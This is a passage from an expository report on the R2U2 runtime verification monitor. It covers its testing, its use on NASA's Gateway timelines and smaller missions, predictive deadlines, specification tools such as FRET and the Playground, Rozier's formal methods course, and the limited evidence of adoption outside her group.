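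Because of this choice, the laboratory also tested its code more thoroughly. By 2022, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier had 66 tests of individual functions, which ran 98.1% of the lines in R2U2's C version but only 52.3% of the branches. They attribute the low branch coverage to debugging code that the flight version leaves out. They also compared R2U2's output with that of a slower, simpler program on more than 2,000 combinations of formulas and inputs. These tests can't prove the code correct, but they check the code itself, which the Isabelle/HOL proofs don't cover.

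The NASA team later also used R2U2 on the ground, to check timelines for Gateway. These were sequences of tasks, with branches and parallel activities, that engineers would validate on Earth before sending them to the station. A model checker could cover every possible execution of a timeline, but complex timelines might have too many executions to check. Full simulation with the flight software ran only slightly faster than real time. Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) instead simulated only the events in a timeline, many times over, with random start times, durations and command failures. R2U2 checked each run, and when it returned a verdict of "false", a reporting tool identified the task that caused it.

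A fault that occurs in one execution out of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 random trials. Engineers can add unusual values by hand to make such faults more likely to appear. R2U2 expects evenly spaced time steps, but the simulated events came at irregular times, so the Iowa State team wrote a conversion and proved it correct. Dabney and colleagues called the integration successful and credited close cooperation with Iowa State, but they did not report how many timeline errors were found.

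Their slides date from March 2026, the month NASA shifted its plans from the station to a base on the Moon's surface. NASA suspended work on Gateway and assigned the station's propulsion module to a different mission, according to hashmag.gr's *Η NASA ζήτησε από τη Northrop Grumman να σταματήσει την εργασία*, a Greek news report from June. The European Space Agency intends to continue developing the station, according to a second-hand report, Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026). Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) describes Northrop Grumman's plan, as of August, to reuse technology from the station's habitation module in demonstration missions for the Moon base. That technology includes autonomy, but the reuse may not extend to the Vehicle System Manager, because it was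 a separate layer above the individual modules.

R2U2 thus never ran aboard Gateway in space. NASA did select and integrate the tool, which counts as adoption, but the mission that would have tested it in operation has lost its main sponsor.

### The smaller cases

Nova Somnium, an Iowa State student rocket, crashed at a competition in 2019 after its air brakes engaged before the motor had burned out. *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, by Hertz, Luppen and Rozier, presents specifications for detecting such faults on the brakes' small microcontroller. They argue that detecting the fault in flight would have prevented the crash. That is plausible, but the rocket would also have had to retract the brakes in time, and the researchers knew which fault to look for.

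The group's work on a high-altitude balloon dealt with telemetry, the data the balloon sent back. The group also reports that the R2U2 monitor found a timing fault in a flight plan in a traffic management system for drones. Engineers can check a plan before takeoff, so this finding alone doesn't show that the monitor worked in the air.

The group says that Japan's space agency, JAXA, was running R2U2 on a 2021 satellite mission. It cites emails and a video call from late 2020, in which JAXA asked how to embed R2U2 with a guaranteed memory limit of 200 kilobytes. The rule for sizing queues in advance helps meet that kind of limit. The correspondence shows serious interest from another space agency, but it does not establish that R2U2 flew.

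### When a verdict comes too late

CySat-I's rules mostly concern the current reading or the one before it, so R2U2 can evaluate them immediately. Rules about the future take longer to evaluate, and some responses have to start before a rule is broken. For example, if a drone takes two seconds to pull out of a descent, a warning that it is already too low is of little use.

In the laboratory's method, model predictive runtime verification, an engineer sets a deadline for the verdict on a specification. If the data received by then do not settle the formula, the monitor uses a model of the system to predict the missing states. Suppose a drone must stay at or above 75 metres for the current step and the next three, `G[0,3] (altitude ≥ 75)`, and its altitude at steps 0, 1 and 2 is 100, 90 and 80 metres. Ordinary R2U2 must wait until step 3. With a deadline at step 2, a model that continues the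 trend predicts 70 metres at step 3, so the monitor reports "false" one step earlier.

An early verdict is less certain because it relies on a prediction. If the drone was about to level off at 80 metres, the verdict is a false alarm and may trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre. The correctness proofs for R2U2's algorithms cannot remove this risk, because it comes from the predictive model. Prediction also works better for physical quantities such as altitude than for events such as a missing acknowledgement, which may give no warning.

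In *Resource-Aware Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Mixed-Abstraction-Level Systems of Systems*, Rozier, Jones and Wongpiromsarn (2024) extend MLTL with such deadlines and report a first integration into R2U2. Their example uses F1TENTH, a platform of small self-driving race cars, with deadlines of 5 and −2. The negative deadline presumably means that the verdict is due two steps before the moment it concerns, so the monitor would have to rely entirely on predictions. The project's summary on CPS-VO, which has the same title as the paper, lists flight tests with swarms of small aircraft as the means of validation. NASA's Gateway team had also considered predicting future states from simple linear trends, an approach that Dabney and colleagues (2021) called promising in preliminary tests.

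### From case studies to flight practice

Case studies can show that a monitor fits a real system and detects particular faults, but they provide less evidence of how much safer the system becomes. Few of these cases include a comparison without the monitor, so they don't show how many robot freezes or satellite failures R2U2 would prevent. A fair comparison would also count false alarms over long periods of normal operation, since an unnecessary recovery action can end a mission.

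Most of the papers come from R2U2's developers, who know how to configure it and have reason to publish successes. Gateway is the main exception, although its engineers had help from the developers. A monitor can detect only what someone has specified. Robonaut2's first specification accurately expressed what the experts believed, but it failed because the encoder behaved unexpectedly. Without the recording from the robot on Earth, the team might have installed a monitor that checked its specification correctly but gave the wrong diagnosis.

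Rozier's keynote for the TIME 2026 conference, "The Temporal Logic of Flight", is about the gap between research and practice. In her abstract, she describes aerospace as one of the main fields to have driven formal methods from the beginning and asks how well they have worked there in practice. She proposes to review successes on full-scale flight systems, examine how aerospace engineers think about time when they plan operations, and identify the remaining gaps. She does not list those gaps in the abstract, but one example comes from Gateway, where engineers planned in events at irregular times. R2U2 could check their plans only after someone had converted them into evenly spaced time steps.

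## Tool releases, teaching and the people trained

Robonaut2's first specification failed even though the monitor evaluated it correctly. Four years before the group published that work, Rozier had called writing specifications "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying aerospace and other autonomous systems (*Specification*, 2016).

Her figures come from two studies of automated air traffic control. In the first, people spent more than 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the model checker then ran for less than 10. In the second, preparation took over 1,000 person-hours, and the 1,620 model-checking runs that followed averaged about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours of computer time in total. Preparation took far longer than checking in both studies, but Rozier doesn't give separate figures for models and specifications, so it's unclear whether specifications took up most of that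 time. She singles out specifications because people would still have to write them even if modelling were automated. Researchers are working on synthesis, which builds a model automatically from a specification and could eventually remove the work of modelling.

Rozier says some critical NASA systems never had what formal methods researchers would call a formal set of requirements. Other project teams wrote theirs only when testing began. Even requirements written early could mix how a system is built, how it should behave and why it satisfies the regulations, sometimes in one sentence. She compares several ways to get better requirements, including training engineers to write them, extracting them from English documents and inferring them from existing programs. Inference is the most automatic, but a new design has no code to infer from. Inference also treats the code as the specification,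 so a bug could become a requirement.

Rozier also asks how to judge the quality of specifications, how to use them from design through to operation, and how to organise large collections of them. From her experience with R2U2, she describes five kinds of check that recur on real vehicles: ranges, rates of change, relationships between sensors, sequences that should follow a command, and agreement between components. For example, an altimeter fails a rate check if it shows an aircraft falling faster than gravity allows. To organise specifications, she proposed a graph database that would link each formula to the signals it uses. The group's later releases deal mostly with writing and checking formulas.

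### What outsiders can use

Anyone can use and modify R2U2 under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. The public repository contains C2PO and two monitors, one in C and one in Rust, along with example specifications, traces and larger benchmark sets. Its README explains how to build both software monitors but not the FPGA version. C2PO can also check whether a specification is satisfiable if the Z3 solver is installed. The online documentation has separate guides for users and developers.

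*R2U2 V3 Demonstration Artifact* (Johannsen, Jones and colleagues, 2023) packages version 3.0 of the software with everything it needs to run. A script reruns the included cases and compares the results with stored logs, so an outsider can confirm that the program behaves as it did at publication. However, the logs come from the group that wrote the software.

Version 3.0 also introduced a new specification language. The older one followed the design of the hardware monitor, so engineers needed to know R2U2's internals to write complicated rules clearly. In the new language they can name parts of a formula and use "foreach" to apply one rule to a set of sensors. This should prevent copying mistakes like the apparent one in the published Robonaut2 formulas.

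The R2U2 Playground, a website released in 2025, lets people try the monitor without installing it. A user enters a specification and a trace, then steps forwards or backwards through the trace while a timeline shows the verdicts as they arrive. Aurandt and colleagues note that two other monitoring tools, RTLola and TeSSLa, already had playgrounds. But those tools use their own languages, and most monitors for temporal logic had no visual interface.

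Stepping through a trace can expose a misunderstanding that no satisfiability check would find. For the pitch-up rule from the first section, an engineer who wants a climb within two seconds of the manoeuvre's end could enter a trace in which the aircraft pitches up from second 0 to second 20 and climbs only at second 21. With `F[0,2] climbing` on the right of the arrow, the verdict at step 0 is "false", which would alert the engineer to the mistake, while with `F[20,22] climbing` it is "true". Both formulas are satisfiable, so the engineer needs an example to tell which one expresses the intended rule.

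The engineer still has to think of a revealing trace. WEST, the regular-expression tool, removes that need because its patterns cover every satisfying trace, but the list of patterns can grow long. `F[0,300] p` would have 301 patterns if they were listed as in the earlier example, `F[0,1] p`. WEST therefore suits short formulas, or shortened versions of long ones.

Another release, MoXI, is a common language for exchanging models between model checkers. These tools often read different input languages, so comparing two of them can mean writing a model twice. Iowa State University's *Chris Johannsen* lists a 2024 paper on the MoXI tool suite. Its eight authors include Natarajan Shankar of SRI International, Cesare Tinelli of the University of Iowa and Moshe Vardi of Rice University. A shared format is useful only if other groups adopt it, which is more likely when several established groups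 helped design it.

### Contracts that can be inactive

The Gateway team's requirements are assume-guarantee contracts, each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. In ordinary logic, such a contract is an "if ... then" formula, so a monitor can report "true" for an entire flight without ever testing the guarantee.

R2U2 3.0 can give contracts a third verdict. A contract is "inactive" when its assumption is false, "true" when both parts are true, and "false" when the assumption holds but the guarantee doesn't. The acknowledgement rule from the first section has the assumption `cmd` and the guarantee `F[0,3] ack`. On the same eight-step trace, the two kinds of verdict are:

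| Steps | Command? | Acknowledgement in time? | Ordinary verdict | Contract verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | not needed | true | inactive |
| 1 | yes | yes | true | true |
| 2 and 3 | no | not needed | true | inactive |
| 4 | yes | no | false | false |
| 5 to 7 | no | not needed | true | inactive |

The contract verdicts show that the system received two commands and acknowledged only one in time. The ordinary formula makes the system look fairly reliable because it is true at seven of the eight steps.

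The difference matters even more if a wiring fault stops the monitor from receiving any commands. The ordinary formula would then be true throughout, as on a perfect flight, but the contract would stay inactive, and an engineer who knew that the computer had sent commands would see that something was wrong. Rozier's 2016 paper discusses the design-time form of this problem, called vacuity, in which a requirement passes only because its condition can never occur. The third verdict doesn't show why a contract stayed inactive, and for an emergency procedure, inactivity may be the desired result.

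### From structured English to a monitor

These tools still require someone to write temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and translates them into temporal logic. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of requirements for a robot that helps people dress, lists the fields of a FRETISH sentence in their fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory.

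In FRETISH, the acknowledgement rule would be roughly `when cmd the receiver shall within 3 steps satisfy ack`. The condition `when cmd` becomes the left side of the arrow in `cmd → F[0,3] ack`, the timing `within 3 steps` becomes the interval `[0,3]`, and the response becomes `ack`. The component, `the receiver`, is the part of the system that has to comply, and it doesn't appear in the formula.

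Other sentences are harder to turn into MLTL. FRET produces LTL, so if the writer sets no time limit, somebody has to choose one for the MLTL version, such as the length of the mission. A requirement with a probability has no direct equivalent, because an MLTL formula is either true or false on a given trace. Even the simple rule is ambiguous if the command signal stays on for five steps. The MLTL formula starts a new deadline at each step, but the writer may have wanted only one, starting when the signal came on.

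Aurandt, Johannsen and colleagues presented a link between FRET and R2U2 in *From Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors for Resource-Constrained Systems* at NFM 2026, the NASA Formal Methods Symposium. By November, *Plenty to FRET About* listed R2U2 among the tools for which FRET can generate verification conditions. Before the new link, NASA researchers had used a program called Ogma to connect FRET to Copilot, one of the monitoring tools that the Gateway team compared with R2U2. The new link removes an advantage that Copilot had with engineers who already use FRET.

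It also brings R2U2 closer to the people who know what a system should do, which matters because Rozier identified specification as the bottleneck. But FRET can only formalise what those people believe, so Robonaut2's first specification would still have failed if it had been written in FRETISH.

### The Applied Formal Methods course

Rozier's 2016 paper listed training engineers to write their own specifications as one option, with the steep learning curve as its main drawback. She teaches a course that addresses this. *On Teaching Applied Formal Methods in Aerospace Engineering* (Rozier, 2019) explains that flight certification rules and several high-profile accidents have made formal methods a desirable skill for many engineering jobs. The rules she cites include DO-178B and DO-178C for airborne software, DO-254 for airborne electronics, and DO-333, a supplement on using formal methods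 to meet DO-178C.

The course takes undergraduates and graduate students. Its approach comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Given a verification problem, students should be able to tell which methods apply, which tools exist, what a tool's output proves about the system, and which parts of the safety case need other evidence. After proving a property of a model, students may forget that the proof doesn't cover physical faults in the real aircraft, such as a loose connector.

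Iowa State University lists the current version of *Applied Formal Methods* as a three-credit spring elective, open to students who have taken a particular aerospace or algorithms course. The course starts with classical logic and moves on to LTL, including how to encode English sentences in it. Students then model real systems and check them with tools popular in industrial verification laboratories, including theorem provers and two types of model checker. Explicit model checkers examine states one at a time, while symbolic ones handle large sets of states as formulas. Later topics include synthesis and timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Assessed work in 2019 included exercises, exams and projects. The university also lists the same content and goals under a lower course number.

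MLTL isn't among the course's listed topics, but Aurandt and colleagues used the Playground to teach it and runtime monitoring in the course and at the 2025 Summer School on Formal Techniques. They plan to add more teaching features in response to students' questions.

Rozier's summary of the 2019 paper reports no measured learning outcomes. The current course pages list what students should be able to do by the end, but not how many can. One way to measure the course's effect would be to give the same English requirements to engineers who had taken it and to similar engineers who hadn't, then count the mistakes in their formulas. This would also show whether training reduces the bottleneck or only helps people understand it better.

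### Students and collaborators

Two doctoral students have public profiles that name Rozier as their supervisor. One of them, Chris Johannsen, finished a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Iowa State in 2021 and went on to a doctorate in computer science in the laboratory. In 2021 he was first author of a paper on OpenUAS, an open-source drone system. He later led the paper on R2U2 3.0 and worked on MoXI and on shrinking monitors with equality saturation. Iowa State also lists internships for him at the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the chip-design software company Siemens EDA, and SRI.

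Gamboa Guzmán, a doctoral student in mathematics who worked as a research assistant in the laboratory, mentored the temporal logic group in Iowa State's research programme for undergraduates in the summer of 2022. The group built the first version of WEST, whose algorithm Wang and colleagues later verified in Isabelle/HOL. Students also built CySat-I, a satellite on which the laboratory could test R2U2.

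For other people, the best public record is the work they published with Rozier, though authorship alone doesn't distinguish a student from a postdoctoral researcher or an outside partner. Rohit Dureja appears on seven of the papers from 2018 to 2022 that Iowa State University lists for Rozier, including the work on checking many similar designs. By 2024, Dureja was at IBM. *Toward Exhaustive Sequential Redundancy Removal* (Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster way to find pairs of logic gates that always behave identically, so that chip designers can remove one of each pair. The method made equivalence checks between circuits 2.1 times faster. Rozier was the only author from outside IBM. Jason Baumgartner and Robert Kanzelman of IBM had already published with Dureja and Rozier in 2019 and 2020, so Dureja's move continued an existing collaboration, though in chip design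 rather than aerospace.

Jianwen Li and Rozier have worked together on the first complete satisfiability checker for MLTL, the formula progression algorithm, and tools that search for bugs in hardware models. Katherine Kosaian, who led the Isabelle/HOL proofs about MLTL, now supervises a doctoral student in formal verification at the University of Iowa. She is the clearest example of a coauthor on the group's papers training researchers at another university.

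Brian Kempa led the Robonaut2 study and the testing of R2U2 for Gateway, and Pei Zhang worked on the Robonaut2 monitor and version 3.0. The 2023 demonstration package lists Google as an affiliation alongside Iowa State. The other three authors were at Iowa State, so the Google affiliation presumably belongs to Kempa, Zhang or both. Alexis Aurandt led the work on CySat-I, the Playground and the link to FRET, and was still at Iowa State in 2025. Kempa, Aurandt and Johannsen each worked on both the monitor's software and its use on a real system, and aerospace companies would find it hard to hire people with both kinds of experience.

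### Signs of use outside the group

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 8,657 downloads of R2U2's two Rust packages, an average of about 500 for each of their 17 versions. Automated systems can download a package many times without anyone using it, so the number of users could be far smaller. No other package in the index depends on either of them. Johannsen and Aurandt opened all 13 recorded issues (bug reports or suggestions) and 12 of the 13 proposed code changes. The other came from an account that appears to belong to Rosentrater, another of the group's co-authors.

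These figures show no community of outside developers around R2U2, but they could easily omit its most important users. Gateway used the C version, which the Rust counts exclude, and aerospace teams may keep their copies private. JAXA asked its questions by email and video call, so they don't appear in the public issue list.

Aurandt and colleagues report that sharing the Playground with interested organisations, including Collins Aerospace, Kansas State University and NASA, made R2U2 easier to adopt. They don't describe a system at Collins or Kansas State that uses R2U2. Visiting a website takes much less commitment than adding a monitor to an aircraft, so the evidence for those two supports only that they were interested in the tool.

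Citations show that other researchers know about R2U2, but not whether they have used it or understand how it works. For example, the group says that a 2018 taxonomy of runtime verification tools included R2U2 but wrongly stated that it translates formulas into automata. The group also mentions a 2020 case study at ETH Zürich.

Johann Schumann of NASA Ames helped to create R2U2, so his papers with Rozier document its origins rather than its adoption by a new user. According to Iowa State University, Rozier helped to found the NASA Formal Methods Symposium in 2008 and has served on its steering committee since. This work shows influence on the research community, but not necessarily use of her group's software.

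NASA's requests for changes are better evidence. The 2023 demonstration package includes thanks to the Gateway team for suggesting new features. Users at NASA also asked for a way to enter long traces without writing out every time step, a request people rarely make until they have tried a tool on their own data. The group added a notation to the Playground that lets one line stand for many steps.
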